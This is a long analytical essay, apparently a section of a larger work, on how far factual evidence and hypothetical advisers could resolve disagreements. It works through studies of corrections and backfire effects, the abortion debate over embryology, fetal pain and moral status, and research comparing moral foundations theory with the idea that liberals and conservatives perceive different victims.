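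Journalists took this to mean that corrections generally make things worse, although the other three experiments had shown no such effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that none backfired. Nyhan and Reifler joined them for another study, where correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported. Nyhan's *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) describes backfire effects as extremely rare.

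The immigration surveys show how easily a backfire effect can appear by chance. A reader who saw only the 2006 result would think that correcting people made them more hostile to immigrants, and one who saw only the 2008 result would think it made them less hostile. Rekker also found a hint of backfire among Republicans on climate policy, but it was only marginally significant and was one of many comparisons he made.

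Nyhan argues that false beliefs persist because the effects of corrections fade while politicians and the media keep repeating the claims. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who accepted that he was born in the United States rose, but by 2012 it had fallen back to its previous level. Corrections also tend not to reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

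### Longer corrections

Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*, tried a much more thorough correction. Just before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 871 conservative Republicans. Half studied about 24 short lessons on election security and on false claims of fraud by both parties. They could take notes and ask an AI tutor questions, and they earned small bonuses for correct quiz answers, whether or not they agreed with the material. A control group studied the three branches of government in the same way.

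The lessons raised confidence in American elections by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and confidence in the 2020 election by about 11. Among people who started below the midpoint, the gains were about 15 points. Roughly a third of each effect remained two weeks later. This estimate is probably cautious, because Trump had won in the meantime, which may have raised the control group's confidence, and because the researchers assumed that anyone who did not return had gone back to their original view. But people who agree to a long course of study for about nine dollars may be more open to information than most.

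Stagnaro and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they were too brief, but some shorter messages have worked. *Can Official Messaging on Trust in Elections Break Through Partisan Polarization?* reports that public information videos from election officials influenced voters of all partisan leanings. According to Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025), warning people about false claims and explaining how officials secure elections also raised confidence. Nyhan, who worked on that study, attributes the increase to facts people had not heard before.

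These results are good evidence that facts can change beliefs closely tied to a party. They are weaker evidence about moral disagreement, because whether fraud decided an election is a factual question. Stagnaro and colleagues did not test whether people who came to trust elections also changed their minds about how elections should be run.

### Why policy views change so little

One explanation is that researchers corrected the wrong fact. Someone who opposes immigration because she expects it to lower her wages has little reason to change her mind on hearing that 12% of the population was born abroad. In *A Meta-Analysis of Attitudes Towards Migrants and Displaced Persons*, Weber, Stoop and colleagues (2025) combined 118 studies and found that people are more welcoming to migrants whose occupation, education or language skills help the economy. This would explain why Haaland and Roth's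 evidence about jobs had more effect than Hopkins and colleagues' population figures. It explains the Danish result less well, since opponents of immigration often mention crime and welfare.

A capable adviser could largely overcome this problem. A survey has to give everyone the same few facts, whereas an adviser could ask Ruth what worries her about immigration and investigate that. She might not know what her view depends on, but the adviser could try other facts if the first ones didn't change her view.

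The correction may also have been too small or too brief. After years of news and conversation, one sentence in a survey may remove only part of the error. If someone who believed that 28% of Americans were born abroad lowered her estimate by 11 points, she would still be five points too high. Surveys can also miss real changes of opinion. The true figure brought Daniel much closer to supporting the speed limiters, but a survey with only a yes-or-no question about his support would have recorded no effect.

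An adviser's patience should help here, because it could return to a subject over months, answer objections and repeat what the person it advises had forgotten. *Hacking Anti-Immigration Attitudes and Stereotype* (Giunti, Guariso and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a test with 4,500 students in northern Italy, an educational programme improved attitudes and behaviour towards immigrants. The programme corrected misperceptions, but it also involved discussion between groups and changed what students thought others approved of, so the corrections may not explain all of the improvement. Patience is also useful only if Daniel keeps listening, and Stagnaro and colleagues had to pay people to study.

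People may also accept the correction and shift to another argument, which is sometimes factual too. The University of Copenhagen's *Evidence of discrimination does not sway public support for policies* describes a survey in which evidence of discrimination did not increase Danes' support for measures against it. When asked why people with Muslim names face discrimination, 76% agreed that a perceived clash between Danish and non-Western norms was a cause. An adviser could investigate that explanation too, and any that followed. Hogue Rovelo and colleagues looked for such a shift but found no sign that people who had learned the truth about food stamps began to worry more about immigrants' effect on American culture.

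Changing the standard is harder to deal with, because an adviser cannot correct a standard by citing a fact. It could ask people to state their standards in advance. If Daniel said that 75% certainty would justify action on climate change, then demanded 100% after learning that scientists were 99% sure, the adviser could remind him of his first answer, which might embarrass him into reconsidering. But he might have named the first figure carelessly, and people are entitled to revise their standards when they see what follows from them, so the adviser could not overrule the change.

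The last explanation is that the policy view rested on values, in which case no adviser who only supplies facts could change it. Rekker thinks something like this happened on inequality. Most Republicans wanted smaller income differences than they believed existed, but they did not think it was the government's job to reduce them. Learning that the differences were even larger gave them no reason to change their minds. Yet this objection to redistribution may have a factual part too. Kuziemko and colleagues found that low trust in government partly explained why information had so little effect on policy views. Someone who thinks the government would waste the money might support redistribution if she learned that it would not.

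A failed correction therefore cannot show by itself that a view rests on values, because each of the other explanations could produce the same result. In *Political Polarization*, Noray, Noray and Zhu (2025) registered a more direct test, a survey that would ask people what benefits and drawbacks they expect from a policy and whether they would switch sides if they knew for certain that they were wrong about them. Like Gallup's question about deterrence, the survey relies on people to predict their own reactions, but it lets them name the facts that matter to them.

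## Abortion, where agreed biology leaves moral status open

Someone who asks when a human life begins may want to know when a new organism comes into existence, when it acquires a soul, or when it becomes wrong to kill it. Many people think the abortion dispute depends on this question, but Ruth and Daniel's advisers couldn't answer all three versions of it with biology alone. The claims people make about abortion fall into at least five groups, and evidence helps with some far more than others.

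| Kind of claim | Example | Could evidence settle it? | How far has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryology | Fertilisation produces a new organism | Yes | Almost completely |
| Fetal pain | A fetus can feel pain at 20 weeks | Perhaps never completely | Researchers agree about the body's reactions but not about feeling |
| Effects of bans | Bans lead women to unsafe abortions | Mostly | Partly, and new data keep arriving |
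| Religion | An embryo has a soul | Not by any method both sides accept | Not at all |
| Moral status | Killing an embryo is as wrong as killing a child | Not by itself | It can show what an embryo is like, but not how much that matters |

### What biologists agree on

Embryology is the easiest part for an adviser to settle. A sperm and an egg fuse into a single cell, the zygote, which has its own genome and can develop into an adult. Jacobs (2018), in *Biologists' Consensus on 'When Life Begins'*, tested whether biologists would also say that a human life begins at fertilization. He emailed 62,469 academic biologists worldwide, and 5,502 of them, fewer than 9%, gave usable answers. They marked three statements as correct or incorrect, and many also answered the question in their own words.

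| View | All who answered | Very pro-choice | Very pro-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation in mammals produces a new organism in the first stage of its life cycle | 91% | 90% | 97% |
| A mammal's development begins with fertilisation | 88% | 88% | 92% |
| Fertilisation marks the beginning of a human's life | 75% | 69% | 92% |
| Own words: a human's life begins at fertilisation | 68% | 60% | 89% |

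Jacobs's headline figure was 95%, but it included everyone who accepted at least one of the three statements. A biologist who accepted the statement about mammalian development but rejected the third, about a human's life, would have counted as agreeing that a human's life begins at fertilisation. The 75% who accepted the third statement is a better measure of agreement on the disputed claim.

About 85% of the biologists were pro-choice. The very pro-choice and very pro-life biologists gave almost the same answers when the statement was about mammals, but the gap grew to 23 points when it mentioned "a human's life". In his dissertation, *Balancing Abortion Rights and Fetal Rights*, Jacobs (2019) reported that 30% of the very pro-choice biologists wrote that life begins at viability (when a fetus can survive outside the womb) or later, compared with 5% of the very pro-life ones. He suspected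 that the wording had led some pro-choice biologists to answer a moral question instead of a biological one. Politics may also have influenced their views on the biology, but it would be odd for that to happen only when the word "human" appeared.

Jacobs later organised a Supreme Court brief that used the survey in the case that ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. In *When human life begins is a question of politics*, Sarkar (2021), a philosopher and biologist, replied that the survey had no scientific weight because the respondents were self-selected. He compared it to asking 100 people about their favourite sport, hearing back only from the 37 football fans, and announcing that everyone loves football. The low response rate is a weakness, since biologists who thought the question confused may have ignored the email. But the comparison goes too far, because the sample would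 not have been 85% pro-choice if opponents of abortion had been the keenest to reply.

Sarkar's other objection is stronger. The developmental biologist Scott Gilbert has identified five stages that could each plausibly count as the start of a human life: fertilisation, the point about two weeks later when the embryo can no longer split into identical twins, the appearance of a characteristic brain-wave pattern at 24 to 27 weeks, viability at about 24 weeks, and birth. Biologists can tell these stages apart, but Sarkar argues that choosing among them takes a judgment about what it is to be human. If Sarkar is right, Jacobs found agreement about how biologists classify a zygote, which is less than many readers inferred from his title.

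Jacobs's figures imply that about 1,680 biologists accepted the third statement and also called themselves pro-choice, roughly three-quarters of those who accepted it and gave a view on abortion. Opponents of abortion often say their main reason is that life begins at fertilisation, yet these biologists accepted that claim and were still pro-choice. Sarkar noted that only 70 of the more than 60,000 biologists Jacobs had contacted signed his brief, and inferred that they did not agree about when life begins. The low number of signatures may equally mean that most of those who agreed with Jacobs about zygotes did not want to help restrict abortion.

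Jacobs hoped that Americans who accepted the biology would stop arguing about when a fetus is human and discuss when it deserves legal consideration. He did not claim that the biology settles the policy, and he did not test whether learning of the biologists' view changes anyone's mind about abortion.

### Fetal pain and the effects of bans

Whether a fetus feels pain is a factual question, but the most important part of it, whether the fetus consciously feels anything, may be impossible to answer. In the 1990s, Fisk and colleagues compared fetuses that had a needle put into a vein in the liver, which has nerves, with fetuses that had one put into the end of the umbilical cord, which has none. Stress hormones rose within minutes, but only in the liver group, and the painkiller fentanyl weakened the response. *Fetal Pain*, a review by Dominsky and Solt (2026), explains that this is strong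 evidence that a fetus detects and responds to harmful stimuli from about 18 to 20 weeks. It does not establish that the fetus feels anything, because a body can react to injury without consciousness.

Expert bodies disagree about when a fetus can first feel pain. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists says it cannot until at least 24 to 25 weeks, and its British counterpart considers pain unlikely before 28 weeks. Some researchers think it is biologically plausible from 20 to 22 weeks. The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire once argued that real pain requires about a year of development after birth. He now thinks a simpler kind of pain is possible from about 18 weeks of gestation, because it may not require the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?*, Derbyshire (2026) warns that the uncertainty may never disappear, since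 a fetus cannot report what it feels. Even excellent advisers might therefore be able to agree only on a probability.

Even a firm answer about fetal pain would not settle the disagreement about abortion. When Derbyshire first revised his view in 2020, he and a co-author who disagreed with him about abortion agreed that the science could not rule out pain from as early as 12 weeks. They still disagreed about abortion and about whether doctors should always give the fetus pain relief in later abortions. In rich countries with fairly liberal laws, more than nine in ten abortions take place before 13 weeks, so the evidence on pain has little bearing on most of them. If pain were the only objection to later abortions, pain relief would answer it.

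Evidence about the effects of bans is easier to get. According to the Pew Research Center (2022), 53% of Americans felt strongly that making abortion illegal leads women to unsafe abortions from unlicensed providers. States have since begun to test that prediction, and by March 2026, 13 of them banned nearly all abortions. The Biblical Recorder reported that the national total nevertheless reached 1.14 million in 2024, the highest since 2008, though it might have risen further without the bans. Suzanne Bell and colleagues estimated in *US Abortion Bans and Fertility* (2025) that births in 14 states with bans were about 1.7% higher than they would otherwise have been. It seems that the bans prevented some abortions while many women travelled to other states or ordered pills by post.

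An adviser could explain all this to Ruth and Daniel, and it might matter a great deal to someone who supports a ban only to reduce abortions. Someone who thinks abortion is homicide could respond to the same figures by asking for stricter enforcement, since few people would legalise murder on learning that the law against it works badly.

### How people answer the question of moral status

A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. The philosopher Peter Singer accepts that an embryo is a human being from the first moments of its existence, in the sense that it belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*, but he denies that belonging to a species makes killing wrong. He thinks the wrongness depends on characteristics such as rationality, autonomy and self-consciousness, which newborn babies also lack. Most people would reject his conclusion about newborns, but they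 cannot refute him with embryology, because he already accepts it.

Agreeing on moral status would not by itself settle the disagreement over abortion either. In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person. She asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. The violinist is a person, but Thomson thought the reader would be entitled to disconnect from him. Someone who agrees with her could accept everything an opponent of abortion says about the embryo and still defend a right to abortion.

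Many Americans seem to believe both that an embryo is a person and that the pregnant woman alone should decide about abortion. Hartig, Cerda and Kallo (2026), in *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal*, report a January survey of 8,512 adults, 60% of whom wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases. 39% said that the statement that human life starts at conception, "so an embryo is a person with rights", described their views extremely or very well, and another 17% said somewhat well. A third of all adults said that both this statement and one saying that the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman described their views at least somewhat well. That is more than half of those who accepted the embryo statement to at least that degree.

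The first statement is a poor measure of people's views on either biology or status because it joins the two with "so". One of Jacobs's pro-choice biologists who accepted the first half but rejected the second would have no good way to answer. Polls that ask only when life begins have a similar problem. In a survey reported in ChurchLeaders' *Lifeway Research*, 35% of Americans said human life begins at conception, 28% at the first detectable heartbeat, 13% at viability and 13% at birth. The people who chose the heartbeat probably don't think the embryo was dead or belonged to another species before then, so they may be saying when they think it starts to matter morally.

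Jacobs found a sign of this in a separate survey of Americans. Of the 1,108 people who answered both questions, 89% gave the same broad stage of pregnancy for when life begins and when it deserves legal protection. Some may have started with biology and concluded that any human life deserves protection. Others may have decided when protection should begin and then put the start of life at that stage, much as Liu and Ditto's readers adjusted their beliefs about what capital punishment achieves. An adviser that explained embryology could affect the first group's policy views, but would probably only change how the second group describes its position.

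### Sharing a principle and applying it differently

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both believe that killing persons is wrong, and give this principle the same enormous weight. They also both know everything in the same textbook about an embryo at eight weeks. But Ruth thinks the embryo is a person and Daniel does not, so she considers abortion at eight weeks a grave wrong and he considers it permissible.

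Ruth and Daniel's disagreement is hard to call factual in the ordinary sense, because no scan, blood test or other discovery about the embryo would surprise one more than the other. Yet they don't seem to disagree about basic values either. Both might put "do not kill persons" at the top of a list of their moral principles. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a similar problem with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Everyone agrees that the rule excludes cars, but people who support it and know exactly what roller skates are can still disagree about whether it excludes them.

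Something like this may be common. Jacobs asked 1,152 of the Americans in his survey whether all humans deserve the right to life and other human rights, and 96% agreed. In the full sample, 63% were pro-choice. Unless the people he asked were very different from the rest, more than half of them were pro-choice and also believed that all humans have a right to life. Many probably weren't thinking of embryos when they read "all humans". Jacobs recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the percentages may not hold for the country, but people outside that website probably hold both views too.

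Ruth and Daniel may only seem to share a principle. If Ruth means "do not kill human organisms" and Daniel means "do not kill beings that can think and feel", then they have different values and use the same words for them. That may describe Singer and his critics, who have worked out what they mean. But most people have no such definition. They learn the word "person" from clear cases, such as their parents and neighbours, and have to decide for themselves how far it extends. Daniel may be sure that a newborn and a man in a coma are both persons without having a rule that includes them and leaves out the embryo. People's perceptions of who can be harmed may also influence where they draw the line.

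An undecided rule leaves room for argument. Ruth could ask Daniel why a newborn counts if thought is what matters. He could ask her how an embryo that may still split into twins can already be one particular person. Each question uses a fact they both accept to test whether the other applies the word "person" consistently. Either question might change the other's mind without teaching them anything new about embryos or making them give up the principle. The dispute is also about more than a word, because even if they agreed to stop saying "person", they would still have to decide whether the law should protect the embryo.

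So an adviser who supplied only scientific facts would leave this disagreement unchanged. That doesn't make the disagreement radical, because better reasoning might still reduce it. A survey that sorted every dispute into facts or values would have to put this one in a single category, and the estimate of how much disagreement an adviser could remove would depend on that choice.

### Whether religious claims count as facts

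Ruth might instead call the embryo a person because she believes that God gives it a soul at fertilisation. In June 2022, PRRI, an American institute that studies religion and politics, asked people whether they agreed with the statement "My religious faith dictates my views on abortion" (PRRI, 2025). According to Deseret News, 73% of white evangelical Protestants agreed, compared with 33% of white Catholics and 26% of white mainline Protestants. "Dictates" is a strong word, so faith may still have influenced people who did not agree, but less directly.

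PRRI's *Mapping Abortion Views Across the 50 States* (2026), based on interviews with more than 22,000 adults in 2025, reports that 32% of Americans who attend religious services at least weekly want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, compared with 76% of those who seldom or never attend. But religion does not influence everyone in the same way. Support was 27% among white evangelical Protestants and 70% among Black Protestants. Both groups are highly religious, Religion News Service noted in covering Pew's 2022 survey, but 72% of white evangelicals and only 38% of Black Protestants said life begins at conception. Opponents of legal abortion also differ from supporters on matters that have little to do with embryos, such as whether society has become "too soft and feminine", which 63% of opponents and 31% of supporters told PRRI it had. Some people who say their faith dictates their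 view may be giving only part of the explanation.

There is a good case for treating the belief in a soul as factual, because it is a belief about how the world is. Either embryos have souls or they don't, and Ruth doesn't think her wishes affect which is true. If Daniel became convinced that an eight-week embryo has an immortal soul, he might well turn against abortion while keeping all his present values. Under the definition used for their other disputes, their disagreement about the soul would therefore belong to the factual part. Calling it a difference in values would also misdescribe Ruth, who may value exactly what Daniel does but believe that embryos also have what they both value.

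The case against is first that nobody can say what observation would settle the question. Believers and unbelievers would predict the same medical findings about an embryo. They also disagree about what counts as evidence, since Ruth may trust scripture or her church and Daniel may not. Many religious claims also contain a moral judgment. Saying that a being has a soul often includes saying that nobody may kill it, and "God forbids abortion" is an order as well as a description. Some philosophers would add that certain metaphysical questions, perhaps including whether Ruth is the same individual as the zygote she developed from, have no true answer for an adviser to find.

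Both sides have a point, because a claim can be factual even if no adviser could settle it. The claim that an embryo has a soul seems to be of this kind. A careful adviser could tell Ruth what her church teaches, how its teaching has changed and what the best arguments on each side are. If Daniel's adviser did the same, the two advisers would agree about everything they said but leave open whether the embryo has a soul.

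Learning when the soul arrives might not end the dispute over abortion, even among believers. In its *Declaration on Procured Abortion* (1974), the Vatican deliberately left that question open. It argued that the soul's probable presence is enough to condemn the practice, since anyone who has an abortion would be risking the death of a person. Van den Haag's defence of executions had the same form, but the risk he had in mind was to the victims of future murderers. Thomson's argument would still apply if the fetus were found to have a soul, because the violinist presumably has one.

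"Agreement on every fact" is therefore a much stronger assumption than it sounds. If the facts include religious and metaphysical claims, Ruth and Daniel must already agree about whether God exists, what God wants and whether an embryo has a soul. That agreement would remove many of the differences that now separate religious people from secular ones, so the two might well argue less about abortion. If the facts include only what evidence can settle, advisers might one day bring about agreement on them, but Ruth could accept all their advice and still believe that abortion kills someone with a soul.

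## American liberals and conservatives on who can be harmed

In the United States, liberals and conservatives disagree about abortion, immigration, policing, flag burning and the environment. Some psychologists think the two sides have different values. Others think both sides judge by the same value, preventing harm, but disagree about who is likely to suffer it. The second explanation sounds hopeful for Ruth and Daniel, because who gets hurt seems to be a question of fact that their advisers could answer.

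### Different values or different victims

The best-known version of the first explanation is moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed with several colleagues. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) summarises the theory as saying that human morality grows out of five kinds of intuition, about care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers disgust and contamination. Everyone has all five to some degree, but American liberals emphasise care and fairness more than conservatives do, and conservatives emphasise loyalty, authority and purity more. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes this as a difference in moral weight. If that is right, the political divide resembles the one between Ruth and Daniel, who fully agreed on the facts about the speed limiters but still valued the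 freedom to drive fast differently.

Researchers usually measure the foundations with a questionnaire that asks how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and whether people agree with statements such as "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue." Critics complain that the questions favour conservatives, for example by asking about loyalty to preachers and not to union leaders. But when researchers told people to think of a politically moderate group, conservatives still endorsed loyalty, authority and purity more strongly than liberals did, according to *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*. When the people in need of care were conservatives, though, conservatives endorsed care more than liberals did. So the difference in values seems to be real, though some of the apparent difference is loyalty to one's own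 side. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports that Americans know which side cares more about each foundation but overestimate how far apart the sides are.

The second explanation is the theory of dyadic morality, from the psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues. A dyad is a pair, here someone who does harm and someone who suffers it. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) begins with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gish" is not a word, but readers condemn the man anyway, because they recognise an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. According to the theory, an act seems more immoral the more closely it fits this pattern, though broken norms and bad feelings also contribute to the judgment. Loyalty and purity are genuine values on this view, but people hold them because they see harm in violating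 them.

In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a 2015 post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chelsea Schein and Gray asked readers to imagine two torments: being denied the person one loves and burning forever in a pit of fire. A liberal sees the first when the law forbids gay couples to marry, while a conservative who believes in hell may see the second when the law allows it. Both want to prevent suffering, but they disagree about which law would cause it.

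### Twelve studies of vulnerability

Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, which reports twelve studies with more than 6,000 American participants in total. To measure what they call assumptions of vulnerability, they asked participants to rate people, animals or things from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely) on whether each was "especially vulnerable" to being harmed, to mistreatment and to victimisation, then averaged the three ratings. They included the word "especially" because almost everyone agrees that people in general can feel pain. An earlier version of the paper covers eight of the studies and a pilot, in which an orphan girl averaged 4.13 and the chief executive of a large company averaged 1.85.

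The main studies compared four groups of targets, including "the othered", a sociological term for people outside the centre of power. The table gives figures from the earlier version. The averages and the first set of correlations come from a study of 932 people, and the last column comes from a national sample of 1,832 religious Americans. A negative correlation means that conservatives rated the group as less vulnerable than liberals did.

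| Group | Targets | Average vulnerability (1 to 5) | Correlation with conservatism | Same, religious sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | 4.06 | −0.36 | −0.25 |
| The othered | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87 | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| The powerful | Authority figures, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45 | +0.29 | +0.15 |
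| The divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78 | +0.26 | +0.08 |

Strong liberals saw a very large gap between the first two groups and the last two, and strong conservatives saw a much smaller one. Womick and colleagues suggest that liberals think vulnerability depends on a person's group, while conservatives think anyone can get hurt.

The two sides still ranked the groups in a similar order. Jake Womick told Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, that even extreme conservatives rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. The University at Buffalo School of Management's press release, *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026), overstates the finding by saying that conservatives view all these groups as equally vulnerable.

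People's ratings hardly changed over a week. The political pattern also appeared when 403 participants rated only abstract definitions of the four groups, so loaded words such as "immigrants" or "police" cannot fully explain it. In another study, 186 people chose between pairs of charities, such as one for refugees and one for police officers. They tended to choose the charity for the group they considered more vulnerable, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

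### How much vulnerability explains

In one study, 400 people judged six scenarios. Three usually offend liberals, such as the long detention of immigrants at the Mexican border. The other three usually offend conservatives, such as students burning the American flag. Participants also rated how vulnerable the possible victim in each scenario was, including the flag.

Vulnerability ratings predicted moral judgments better than political ideology did. When the researchers took these ratings into account, the standardised link between ideology and judgment fell from 0.47 to 0.29 for the scenarios that offend liberals and from 0.39 to 0.26 for those that offend conservatives. About three-fifths of the link remained in the first case and two-thirds in the second. These figures suggest that more than half of the political difference would survive even if advisers could bring everyone to agree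 about who is vulnerable. Three survey questions are a rough measure of perceived vulnerability, and a better one might explain more of the difference. But if people's moral views affect whom they see as vulnerable, the figures would overstate what advisers could do.

Another study asked 484 people about eight issues, including transgender rights and the regulation of health insurance, to compare vulnerability with moral foundations as explanations of their opinions. According to Dolan, vulnerability explained differences of opinion that the foundations could not, and it was a much stronger predictor than they were on issues involving the environment and marginalised groups. Summarising their studies, Womick and colleagues say that vulnerability "usually" explains the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the foundations do.

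The comparison is not quite fair, however, because people who rate the vulnerability of transgender people are judging the same group whose rights are at issue, while the foundations questionnaire asks mostly about general principles. A general question usually predicts a specific opinion less well than a specific question does, even if the principle is what matters. Vulnerability also does not make the foundations redundant. In the study of 932 people, the researchers first used ideology and the foundations to predict how wrong people would find various acts, and then added vulnerability. This raised the explained share of the variation by 10 percentage points for acts against the environment, 5 for the othered, 4 for the divine and only 2 for the powerful.

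All of this evidence is correlational, so Womick and colleagues also ran an experiment with 506 people. Everyone read about Nicole French, the head of an investment bank, who is walking to her car after working late. It is almost dark, and a homeless man named James Smith is standing at the entrance to the garage. He asks for money, and she hurries past. One group then wrote a few sentences about how the executive might be vulnerable to harm, a second group did the same for the homeless man, and a control group wrote nothing.

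Writing about the executive raised her vulnerability rating from 2.40 to 2.71. It also made her refusal seem less wrong, with an average rating of 3.85 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.34 in the control group. Writing about the homeless man barely changed the wrongness rating (4.38), perhaps because people already considered him very vulnerable. Dolan says that writing about him made her refusal seem significantly more wrong, but in the earlier version of the paper that is true only in comparison with the group that wrote about the executive.

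The experiment is good evidence that thinking about vulnerability can change a moral judgment, but the change may have a simple explanation. A woman alone at dusk who hurries past a stranger may be afraid of him. Participants who thought about how someone could hurt her would probably have noticed this, and fear is a better excuse than indifference for not stopping.

### Taboo acts that seem to harm nobody

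If people condemn only what they think is harmful, they should not object to an act that harms nobody. Haidt and two colleagues tested this in 2000 with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France. The siblings decide to have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. At first, only 20% of participants said this was OK. An interviewer then argued against their reasons. If they mentioned birth defects, he could point to the contraception, and if they said the siblings would get hurt, he could reply that no harm had been done. By the end, 32% said it was OK. Many of the others could not explain their view but were still sure the act was wrong, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

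This is a serious problem for the idea that moral disagreement is about who gets hurt. The interviewer removed factual objections one by one, roughly as an adviser would, and most people kept their verdict. Haidt concluded that the verdict came from immediate revulsion and that people looked for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that people had not believed the story. They asked 24 students how believable its details were. The students mostly accepted that the pair would keep the secret, but tended to doubt the claim that nobody would be harmed. Their doubt was reasonable, since incest usually damages families and people don't forget this because a story says otherwise. Participants who were repeatedly told that no harm was done may have stopped mentioning harm out of politeness while still expecting it. When Royzman and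 colleagues accounted for people's beliefs about harm and the standards by which they judged, their estimate of how many were truly dumbfounded fell to about zero.

If so, Haidt's interviewer did not meet one of the conditions for settling a dispute, because the people he corrected did not believe him. But Royzman and colleagues' result doesn't show that people cared only about harm. In their earlier studies, people had also said that incest is inherently wrong, or that nobody is supposed to have sex with a relative. Someone who holds such a principle is not dumbfounded, because she has a reason for her verdict, but that reason doesn't depend on Julie or Mark getting hurt.

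Researchers had a similar argument over genetically modified food. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin found that 71% of its American opponents wanted to prohibit it "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". They inferred that evidence would not change these people's minds. In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), Gray and Schein analysed the same data and disagreed. Belief that the food was risky strongly predicted support for regulation among the supposed absolutists, more so than among other participants. Disgust predicted almost nothing once the analysis included risk and anger. Gray and Schein think that these opponents could not imagine the food being safe, so their answers about a world in which it was safe mean little. They compare the question to asking whether child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, because it harms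 children.

The comparison also supports their opponents' view. Many people would say that child prostitution is wrong partly because it exploits a child, and that it would still be wrong for that reason if the child somehow came to no harm. The correlation between perceived risk and opposition is also ambiguous, because people who already object to modified food may be more inclined to believe that it causes cancer.

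Haidt, Jesse Graham and Peter Ditto defended moral foundations theory in a reply that SPSP published. They accept that harm is the most common moral concern, at least in the West, and that people tend to imagine a victim when they see a wrong without an obvious one. Their main objection is that Gray and his colleagues claim all morality comes down to harm but test only whether harm is the most important moral concern. Haidt's group already accepts that weaker claim, so evidence for it does not count against them. They also say that Gray's group compares its theory with a caricature of theirs, in which each foundation is a completely separate mental system. They add that Gray defines harm broadly enough to include offences against institutions and the spirit. If disrespect counts as harm to authority and impurity as harm to the soul, it is hard to see what immoral act could seem harmless.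 Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) had already criticised an earlier statement of Gray's theory for treating moral condemnation and harm to another person as almost equivalent.

Haidt and his co-authors also criticized the evidence that liberals and conservatives think alike. Schein and Gray had used samples of only about 80 to 110 people and had counted moderates as conservatives. Womick and colleagues' larger samples and seven-point scale of ideology largely address that complaint. They don't address the objection that saying the two sides see harm in different places doesn't explain why they do. Perhaps conservatives consider police officers vulnerable because they have read about attacks on officers. They may also already respect the police and therefore notice such attacks more.

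Gray's own theory allows that moral views may shape beliefs about who is vulnerable. Schein and Gray argue that harm makes acts seem wrong and that wrongness makes acts seem harmful. Liu and Ditto's experiment on capital punishment is evidence that moral views can shape beliefs about harm. To the extent that they also shape beliefs about vulnerability, agreement about who is vulnerable would result from moral agreement and could not be used to produce it.

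### Whether perceived harm is a fact or a value

Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of Womick's co-authors, suggests in the University at Buffalo's press release that efforts to reduce political conflict may work better if they address perceptions of vulnerability than if they try to change people's values, "which aren't that different to begin with". Whether AI advisers could help with this depends on what people are doing when they call someone vulnerable.

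Womick and colleagues classify assumptions of vulnerability as "informational assumptions", the psychologist Elliot Turiel's term for beliefs about the world that lead to different moral judgments without being moral judgments themselves. These are close to factual beliefs. But Womick and colleagues also stress that nobody can experience another person's suffering, so everyone has to guess at it from signs such as blood and tears. Gray and Schein went further, writing that scientific evidence about modified food is "irrelevant, because harm is a matter of perception".

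Gray and Schein were explaining why people condemn modified food, which depends on what people believe about the food, not on whether they are right. Evidence might still change those beliefs. Gray and Schein say that perceptions of harm are sometimes incorrect, which is possible only if there are facts about harm. But they also say that these perceptions are intuitive and can resist evidence, so a dispute about perceived harm may be factual and still be difficult for an adviser to settle.

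Some perceptions of harm are plainly factual beliefs. In 1890 the doctor John Harvey Kellogg condemned masturbation by quoting a claim that it had been more disastrous for humanity than plague, war or smallpox. If Kellogg objected only because he believed this, a trustworthy medical adviser could have ended his objection. Ruth may underestimate how often people attack police officers, and Daniel may underestimate how often immigrants are victims of crime. Their advisers could give them the figures. The conservative who fears that gay couples will go to hell also has a factual belief, but the advisers have no agreed way to test it, or to test the belief that an embryo has a soul.

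Other perceptions work more like an optical illusion, in which two lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal. The participants who wrote about the executive learned nothing new about her, but they saw her as more vulnerable because they had spent a few minutes thinking about what could happen to her. If perceived vulnerability depends this much on attention, Ruth and Daniel could know the same facts about the executive and the homeless man and still see different victims, because each was thinking about a different person.

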